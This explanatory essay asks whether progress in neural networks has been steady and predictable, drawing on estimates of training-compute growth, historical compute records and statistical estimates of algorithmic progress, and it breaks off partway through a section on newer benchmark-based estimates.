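# Has Progress in Neural Networks Been Steady and Predictable? Compute, Algorithms and Apparent Jumps

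## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples, and nearly all of today's artificial intelligence runs on them, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. They have improved mainly because developers have trained them with more computing power and researchers have found methods that get more out of that power. Some researchers and company leaders hold that both kinds of progress have continued at a steady, predictable rate for decades. On their account, the moments that startled the public, such as the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022, came when smooth growth took the technology past the point where people could use it or could no longer ignore it.

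That account contains three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. The first is that the inputs, computing power and algorithms, have grown steadily. The second is that someone could have forecast that growth from the data available at the time. The third is that the jumps were threshold effects, which are sudden changes in an outcome that occur when a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical level. Suppose a coding assistant's error rate falls by the same proportion every year. Programmers ignore the tool as long as fixing its mistakes takes longer than writing the code by hand. Once fixing them is faster, most programmers start using it within months, though its error rate never dropped suddenly. The inputs could also have grown steadily while a new idea caused a real jump, and a threshold effect can surprise everyone if nobody knew where the threshold was.

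### Networks, training and compute

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable values called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. Weights make up most of a model's parameters. Parameters are the learned values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

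Training sets the values of a neural network's weights. A language model starts with random weights and reads text in small pieces called tokens, giving a probability to every possible next token. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. The program repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

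The loss is a number that measures a model's error. For a language model, it is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss on that token is 1.39; at one half, the loss is 0.69. Users see products and benchmark scores, not the loss. A benchmark is a standardised test of, say, mathematics or programming, and USCC cautions that a high score does not always carry over to real use. A smooth fall in loss therefore does not by itself show a smooth rise in what people can do with a model.

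Training compute is the total number of FLOP (single additions or multiplications) used to train one model. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 puts the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10^26 FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) uses petaFLOP, units of 10^15 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP is a hundred billion petaFLOP. The dataset relies on estimates from the published literature, so its figures carry some uncertainty.

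Algorithmic progress means any change in method or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an older one did, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. A developer who adopts it and also uses five times as much compute has 15 times as much effective compute as before.

### Logarithmic charts and doubling times

Steady growth can feel like a jump even without a threshold. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each year reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. On an ordinary chart, the line seems to lie flat and then shoot up, and the last increase is larger than all the earlier ones combined, though the rule of growth never changed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2026 that an exponential seems to go very slowly and "then it just zooms past you", as Fortune (2026) reported.

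A logarithmic chart removes the illusion. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and constant exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the line gives the growth rate, which can also be expressed as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year.

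Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles about every 5.2 months (12 / log₂5). It grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each year (log₁₀5). A 10,000-fold rise therefore takes a little under six years, which fits the total growth that Epoch AI reports for the period.

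Small errors in the growth rate compound. A quantity that doubles every six months (4× a year) grows by a factor of about one million in ten years, while one that doubles every 5.2 months grows by a factor of about ten million.

### Steady growth that nobody predicted

A series is steady if its points lie near a straight line on a suitable chart. It is predictable if someone could have drawn the line before the points came in. The recent record has several examples of one without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

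The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale of model ability. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering). The best score among models without that training has risen by 6 points a year. A forecaster who had extended the slower line for two years from that month would have expected a gain of 12 points and seen one of 28. Although both lines are straight, the forecaster could not have inferred the slope of the later one from the earlier one.

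Growth in computing hardware, by contrast, has slowed. The total capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. That change would be barely visible on a chart spanning seventy years and many factors of ten, but for somebody planning two years ahead, it is the difference between 36 times as much new capacity and about six times. Averages also hide spurts. The performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to a new generation of chips.

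Progress looks more predictable in hindsight because analysts redraw their trend lines as data arrive. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology, is unusually open about this practice in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Its researchers reassess the best-guess trend at each new data point. When progress speeds up, they generally start a new, faster trend at the third point, and from then on they treat the faster progress as normal. This is a sensible way to keep a record, but it means that a good fit today is no evidence that anyone could have drawn the line in advance.

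Anthropic's staff believed every year that the pace of growth could not last, and every year it did, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* (2026). In this account, the trend was steady, but even the people closest to it had little confidence that it would continue.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures how sudden an advance was in years of progress at the earlier rate. It divides the size of the advance by the previous yearly gain, then subtracts the years that passed. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers report discontinuities above ten years as substantial and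 those above a hundred as large. They call a discontinuity robust only when the earlier trend was clear enough to make a departure from it meaningful. Because the method subtracts the years that passed, a technology that stalls for a long time and then catches up to its old trend does not count as discontinuous.

Technology sometimes advances in large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that produced a robust discontinuity, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 smaller or less robust discontinuities. The researchers looked for suspected jumps, so these counts cannot show how common jumps are.

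A discontinuity measured in years of progress is also harder to reach when the trend is already fast, so "no discontinuity" is a weaker finding in AI than it would be for steamships. With training compute growing 5× a year, a single model would need 5^10 times the expected compute, or nearly ten million times, to count as a ten-year discontinuity, and hardly any model could reach that. The capabilities index began rising faster, and after two years the best models were 16 points above the old trend line. They gained those points gradually, and the gap equals less than three years of progress at the old rate, so it doesn't count as a discontinuity. Yet a forecaster who extended the old line in 2024 would have been badly wrong.

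### The dates

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of neurons in 1943. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing for Edge, also traces the ideas behind deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to the mid-1980s. In 2012 AlexNet, an image-recognition network from Hinton's group in Toronto, beat the older methods of computer vision. Researchers at Google described the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Analysts of training compute divide the same decades into eras with different growth rates.

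### Who holds the claim and who disputes it

Amodei is the claim's most prominent advocate. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he wrote that behind the public's swings between gloom and excitement "there has been a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". A month later, in the interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him what had changed in three years. Amodei answered that the exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", although he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. Two years is a wide margin, because training compute grows by a factor of 25 in that time.

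In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) adds the threshold part of the claim. He argues that people at the companies could see where the curve was heading, while those who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app. He bases this on scaling laws, which in his words "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Strictly, a scaling law is a fitted formula for a model's loss, so the claim that it also predicts general ability needs separate evidence.

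Others have reached similar views by other routes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that technological progress in general always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve". Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argues for a similar view from the histories of engines and chess computers. HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reports that Neil Thompson, Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT examined thousands of real work tasks across the US economy and found AI's abilities rising steadily, without sudden surges. Their result covers what models can do, but not how steadily the inputs grew.

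Brooks thinks the pace of progress depends on new ideas, which arrive on no schedule. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that some take much longer because of false starts or one hard step. A gold rush follows, with major tweaks to the same idea every six months or so. He counts sixty years of research behind today's large language models (LLMs), during which people declared the approach dead many times. On this view, the smooth curves of recent years come from the gold rush and are little help in predicting when the next idea will come. His own record shows how limited foresight can be. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge no earlier than 2023. The date held up, but in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that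 he "had no idea it would be LLMs".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, divides the history differently, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the field is now back to research "just with big computers". He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. Adding data and compute made models better, whereas research offers no such assurance. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and text to train on is finite.

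Much of the disagreement is about whether the change of 2024 continued the earlier scaling or broke from it. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program rewards good results. Amodei told Patel that this is the same scaling as before. In a 2017 document he had already listed the factors he thinks matter most, which include compute, data, training time and a training goal that works at any scale, and had dismissed clever techniques as minor. Sutskever sees a switch from one recipe to another. Both descriptions fit the events, but they lead to different predictions. If any workable goal is enough, progress should continue as long as compute keeps growing, but if workable recipes are rare, it will continue only while people keep finding them. Patel pointed out in the same interview that reinforcement learning has no publicly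 known scaling law like those for earlier training, so outsiders cannot check Amodei's claim as they could check the older one.

People may also keep the claim true by changing what it means. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who works on large computing systems, writes that Amodei's essay treats scaling laws as jagged up close and smooth from afar, much as people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the old rule about the growth of chips, so that it still holds. If any new method can be counted as part of the smooth trend after the fact, the claim can't be used to forecast progress, so a testable version has to name a quantity and a date.

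People don't divide neatly into two camps on this question. Altman describes progress as a smooth curve, but he has also bet that researchers will find a new architecture that is as big a gain as the transformer was, according to *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling language models alone will not reach human-level AI. Yet *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Some of these people also have a stake in the question. Amodei and Altman lead companies whose investors expect the curve to continue, and Sutskever's company is a bet on new ideas.

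Rare ideas might still be predictable as a group. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important successor within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. Both figures fit the formula t / (t + 9) for the chance of a successor within t years. This gives a rough rate for new ideas, with very wide margins, but doesn't predict what the next one will be.

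## Records of training compute from the 1950s to 2026

Training compute is the easiest input to count and has the longest record. Analysts have reconstructed figures for learning systems going back to the 1950s. If neural networks have grown steadily in any respect, the growth should be visible in these figures.

### How analysts estimate training compute

Developers seldom publish the compute used to train a model, so analysts estimate it from other details. In *AI and Compute* (OpenAI, May 2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways of doing this and applied both to AlexNet. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

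The first method counts operations. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step is two FLOP. Backpropagation costs about twice as much as processing the image did, which triples the total. AlexNet's developers trained it on 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

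The second method starts from the hardware. The developers ran two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, for five to six days. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed that it reached 33% of the peak:

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

Both formulas use rounded inputs, so they reproduce OpenAI's results only to within a few percent. The two results differ by 7%, even though the calculations share no inputs. The methods agree less closely in other cases, such as a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs, where they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones.

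The weakest part of the hardware method is its assumption about what share of peak speed the chips reach. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) mentions that its researchers often assumed 10%, while Epoch AI's current guide, *Estimation*, gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs. When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can also infer a model's compute from how much other models needed to reach similar benchmark scores. It grades its estimates by their 90% margins, which are a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, 10 for the middle group and 31 for the speculative group. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, is in the speculative group. A factor of 31 is about two years of growth at the recent rate of 5× a year.

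Errors of that size have little effect on a trend that spans many orders of magnitude, as long as some estimates are too high and others too low. But they matter a great deal when comparing two models or asking whether growth has slowed in the past year.

### From 15 systems to several thousand

Amodei and Hernandez compared 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. In 2019 OpenAI added ten older papers and found that compute had doubled much more slowly from 1959 to 2012, about every two years. OpenAI saw hardly any trace in the compute data of the booms and "winters" (periods when funding dried up) that make up the usual history of AI.

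The fast trend ended almost as soon as it was published. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the previous three years. A model on the earlier trend in 2021 would have needed about 100 times the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

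*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) examined the training compute of 123 systems. It found that compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, an estimate based on only 19 models, and every 5.7 months after that. The paper also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the main group. Compute in this group then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months. Restricting the data to the years that Amodei and Hernandez had studied gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so their earlier figure was a fair description of a short, unusual period.

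The third era is the least certain of the three. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection. Other thresholds changed the growth rates little, but the paper states that confidence in the distinction between large models and the rest is low.

Much of the argument depended on AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. In the older analyses, GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's model-by-model list now gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 300 times lower, without stating a reason. Most of the compute behind these programs went into playing simulated games to generate training data, so a count that leaves out those games might explain the difference. By the new figure, GPT-3 used nearly 500 times as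 much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

After that revision, the same list still shows a stall, but it now runs from September 2016 to early September 2019. Over that period the record rose by only about a third from the 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP used to train GNMT, Google's translation system. By the end of May 2020, GPT-3 had raised it another 36-fold. But OpenAI's estimate for GNMT, which is close to Epoch AI's, includes a multiplier of about 32, the geometric midpoint between 10 and 100, to allow for the extra data used for the finished product. If the true multiplier was nearer 10, the stall was milder.

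Using three times as many estimates as in 2022, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) found that compute for notable models had grown 4.1× a year since 2010. For models among the ten largest when released, growth was 5.3× a year overall but had slowed to about 4.2× from around 2018. The researchers compared a constant exponential growth rate with one that changes partway, refitting both to 1,000 random resamples of the data. For the ten largest, the changing rate fit better in every resample. For notable models in general, no alternative fit reliably better than the constant rate.

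They tentatively attribute the bend to a "compute overhang". Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Past about 10^22 FLOP, developers needed large purpose-built clusters, and growth slowed.

Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds. The current headline figure of 5× a year is measured from 2020, so it excludes the catch-up period.

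| Source | Period and models | Number of models | Doubling time in months (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 2012–2017, large well-known systems | 15 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | 10 added | about 24 |
| Lyzhov | 2018–2021, largest runs | 7 added | over 24 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022, main group | 72 | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) |
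| Sevilla and colleagues | late 2015–2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–2024, ten largest at release | not stated | 5.8 (5.2–6.5) |
| Epoch AI, list to September 2025 | 2010–2025, notable models | 428 | 5.4 (5.0–5.7) |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | since 2020, largest language models | not stated | 5.2 |

The intervals from Sevilla and colleagues are 95% ranges, and Epoch AI's are 90% ranges, converted here from yearly growth. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 5× a year, with a range of 4× to 6×. The record for training compute grew by about 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which is in the lower half of that range. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 after a training run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

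Epoch AI tested how well the trend would have predicted later growth in 2020, using only data from before GPT-3's release. In that data, training compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for the largest. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023. GPT-4 came out that month and used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate falls within the predicted range, but after less than three years the top of the range is already more than eight times the bottom.

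### Moravec's frozen computers

Another record of the early decades shows a long plateau. In *The big freeze*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) charted the power of the computers that AI researchers used, in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The power available to an individual AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, less than Moravec's estimate for an insect, and then doubled every year. Computers became cheaper during the plateau, but funding fell and laboratories bought more machines for less money. In *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the chart, the price of a machine falls from millions of dollars to a few thousand. By contrast, OpenAI's two-year doubling implies that training compute grew about 33,000-fold over the same 30 years.

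The two records are compatible because MIPS measures speed, while training compute is a total that can grow on a machine of fixed speed if the program runs for longer. The trend line that Sevilla and colleagues drew for the years before 2010 passes through roughly 7 × 10^5 FLOP in 1960 and 8 × 10^10 FLOP in 1990. If one instruction performs one operation, a 1 MIPS computer would take under a second to perform the first amount and about a day to perform the second. If an operation takes ten instructions, the second would take about ten days, which was still feasible. By 2009 the line reaches 2 × 10^14 FLOP, which would take more than six years at 1 MIPS, so the growth after 1990 did need faster machines, and Moravec's chart shows them.

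The records also cover different classes of computer. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec thought progress depended on the median researcher's machine or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. A 1 MIPS computer was a supercomputer in 1960 and a typical workstation in 1990. Some of the flatness comes from joining these two points, which compares the best machine of one year with an ordinary machine of another.

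Moravec answered that AI researchers rarely got to use the most powerful computers. The field never had the money, and most of the few supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. A handful of AI laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, which linked thousands of tiny processors. But when Moravec tried to run a robot program on one in 1992, it never ran faster than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop computer ran at 20. The exceptions on his chart are chess, oil exploration and intelligence work, where large computers were funded for prestige or profit. He added that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen machines at once for weeks over the holidays, which adds a lot of training compute without making any one computer faster.

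Anders Sandberg, another commentator, warned that MIPS figures vary with the benchmark and the type of processor, and are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. An error of that size could not make a 33,000-fold rise look like a plateau. More likely, both records are roughly right but cover different things. OpenAI and Sevilla's group tracked prominent systems that learn, while Moravec tracked the computers that ran AI programs in general, most of which did not learn.

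It isn't obvious which record is the better guide to whether progress has been steady. The totals for prominent systems are more relevant if a few large projects drive the field. But if progress depends on how many people can try things out, the power of the ordinary machine matters more, and that stayed flat for thirty years before rising rapidly from around 1990, twenty years before training compute began growing faster. The faint trace of the AI winters in OpenAI's data also seems weaker evidence of steady progress, because funding cuts could have hurt most researchers without showing up in a few famous results.

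### What the recent growth consisted of

Since 2018, developers have enlarged training runs by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips grew 1.69× a year (10th to 90th percentile range 1.50–1.91), training time 1.53× (1.37–1.71) and the speed of each chip 1.41× (1.36–1.48). On a logarithmic scale, these factors account for roughly 40%, 33% and 27% of their combined growth. Multiplied together, they give about 3.6× a year, somewhat below the 4.17× that Epoch AI measures directly, because developers disclose different details for different models. Developers may also be getting more out of each chip, by about 1.1× a year, but that estimate rests on 22 models.

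Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year while the cost of training has grown 3.5×. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4× a year, which is close to the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. On these estimates, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in compute (log 3.5 / log 5).

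Training compute grew for different reasons before and after 2010. In the early decades it grew at about the rate of Moore's law, so researchers could get more compute for the same money. Since then, the growth has come mostly from companies spending more. The recent trend could be just as steady as the earlier one and still be much easier to interrupt, because training budgets are set by a few executives and their investors, who can change their minds, while chips improve through the work of a whole industry. Growth from longer training is also limited, since a run can't take up an ever larger share of the time between one model and the next.

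### Lumpy hardware and a smaller flagship

The total grows smoothly, but chip performance per dollar rises in spurts that follow Nvidia's product generations. According to Epoch AI's figures, the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 chip barely changed from quarter to quarter in early 2023, and the large gain came with the later Blackwell generation. Shipments from individual suppliers change even more abruptly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled in one quarter of 2026.

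Growth in new chip capacity slowed after 2023, from about 6× a year to 2.5×, but the largest training runs did not have to slow too, because the leading developers use only part of the world's chips and can take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. A company can also give more of its own chips to one run. Both kinds of reallocation smooth the totals for training compute, which makes those totals a poor early warning of hardware problems.

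GPT-5 is the clearest break in the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI released it in August 2025 and probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out that February and used an estimated 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

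Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in which stage of training benefited most from extra compute. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training) and then train it further on chosen tasks (post-training). Until about September 2024, most of them spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then the methods behind reasoning models made extra post-training so effective that a developer could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pre-training to match performance that used to require $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more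 experiments and data, and competition left too little time.

Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the details, and Epoch AI calls its tenfold saving a rough estimate. But other leading models also fell short of the trend. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while growth of 5× a year would have taken them to about 56 times. The headline trend held because some companies trained much larger models, but these were not always the best, so the trend is a poor guide to the leading models of that period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more compute than most of its rivals without clearly beating them on benchmarks.

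The result also depends on which compute is counted. The figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a small one, and nobody has settled whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's. As such practices spread, a model's training compute becomes harder to define, which is a separate problem from companies' secrecy about it.

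### How much the records can bear

The early record is thin. Nineteen models over 58 years is about one every three years, so the record could easily miss a burst or stall of a few years in the 1970s. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* (2026) counts 215 models from before 2010 in its database and 3,306 since, and calls the early coverage "quite sparse". Epoch AI took the early models mostly from textbooks and reviews. Textbooks cover work that later turned out to matter, so they don't give a representative sample of what researchers were running at the time.

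Selection also affects the later part of the record. A model can qualify as notable because it was expensive to train, so the database partly selects models by training compute, which its users then measure. This bias is limited because a model can also qualify through citations, number of users or benchmark records. A list of the ten largest models doesn't have this problem, because it is meant to select by size. But a trend among "notable models" isn't necessarily the trend in the whole field. Sevilla and colleagues also left out five models whose compute was unusually low for their time, which makes the trend look slightly more regular than it would with all the data.

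The newest figures cover many models, unlike the oldest, but the companies that train the largest models disclose the least. When Epoch AI infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, it assumes a relation between compute and performance, and it warns users to leave those estimates out of tests of that relation. The estimates also tend to hide models that did unusually well for their size, because an improvement from a method that saved compute would be mistaken for the effect of more compute.

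Important ideas can be almost invisible in records of training compute. In Epoch AI's list, the first transformer took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP to train in 2017, roughly a 900th of what Google had used to train GNMT the year before. That puts it well below the leaders on a chart of training compute, though nearly every large model since has used its design. Even a smooth chart of compute can't show whether ideas like this one arrive steadily.

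### The bend around 2010

The change in the growth rate of training compute is the most serious problem in the record for the claim that progress has been steady for decades. Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump in compute between the early era and the later one, and their growth rates change little whether they place the boundary in 2010 or 2012. They prefer 2010 because deep learning was already developing before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Researchers had trained image-recognition networks on GPUs by 2006, and networks about as deep as AlexNet existed by 2010. Speech researchers were also turning to deep learning before AlexNet's win.

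The absence of a jump is evidence for gradual change, but training compute did not grow at a single steady rate, because growth went from about 1.5× a year to about 4.3×. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from 2010 would have expected compute to rise about 100-fold by 2022. It actually rose about 40-million-fold, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of several hundred thousand.

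Compute followed one regular trend until 2010 and a faster one after it. This can fairly be described as steady growth with a single change in seventy years, but no one could have predicted the date of that change from the earlier figures. It came when researchers found that larger networks were worth the expense and companies began to pay for them. Someone who had noticed in 2006 how well GPUs suited neural networks might have guessed from their knowledge of the field that faster growth was possible.

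## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

Analysts can count training compute, but algorithmic progress has no unit of its own, so they infer it from how much less compute newer published models need to match older ones. Nearly all these estimates show fast progress, but the estimated rates differ by an order of magnitude, and none of the estimates shows that the rate has been constant.

### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

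The simpler method is to pick a score on a test and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used this method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which means the compute needed halved every 16 months.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can vary more than tenfold on a single test, depending on the accuracy chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. They found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, for 80% every 6.7 months, and for 88%, close to the best results of the time, every 0.67 months. An early model can reach a low accuracy with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. The same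 model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a high accuracy, so nearly all the progress is attributed to newer methods.

Each line is also based on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold gain every month, or about 240-million-fold (5^12) a year.

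### A scaling law with a time term

To avoid choosing a score, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to all their models, relating accuracy to training compute, the number of training images and the year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each model they had the size, the amount of training text, the date and the loss on a standard test text. They took an existing scaling law and added time to it:

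L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−a·t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b·t)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. Their preferred version sets E to zero and lets A and B differ between test texts.

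The halving time follows from the two exponential terms. The term A / N^α × e^(−a·t) is the same as A / (N × e^(a·t/α))^α, so waiting t years has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(a·t/α). This factor reaches 2 when t = α × ln 2 / a, which is the doubling time for "effective parameters". For "effective data" the doubling time is β × ln 2 / b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

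1 / T(compute) = 1 / T(parameters) + 1 / T(data)

With the published values, effective parameters double every 11.8 years (α = 0.068, a = 0.004) and effective data doubles every 0.77 years (β = 0.040, b = 0.036). Together, these rates double effective compute every 0.72 years, or 8.7 months, which halves the actual compute needed for a given loss. Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to many random resamples of the data and report a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7× growth in effective compute per year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×.

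The estimate of total progress is more certain than the estimates of its parts, a and b. Neither a nor b differs from zero at the usual significance level. When one is higher in a resample, the other is lower, so their combined effect stays fairly stable. The data therefore cannot show whether developers learned to get more out of each parameter or each piece of text.

The study's best-known figure is larger but less well supported. Extending the estimated rate from 2014 to 2023 implies that algorithms improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. Ho and colleagues saw no gain of even 10,000× in their data, and they note that early researchers were unlikely to have trained models large enough to reveal one. The uncertainty in the rate also compounds over time. Ten years at 8.4 months per halving gives about 20,000×, but the two ends of the interval give about 340×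 and 100 million×. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on the central estimate it accounts for nearly three fifths of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that fitting a formula in effect averages over all the possible scores. But this approach needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and it assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

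### Faster estimates from newer models

Those two studies are now history in one respect, since their data end before reasoning models and before most of today's benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers more recent models by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then relates a model's score to its training compute F:

score = k × ln F + q

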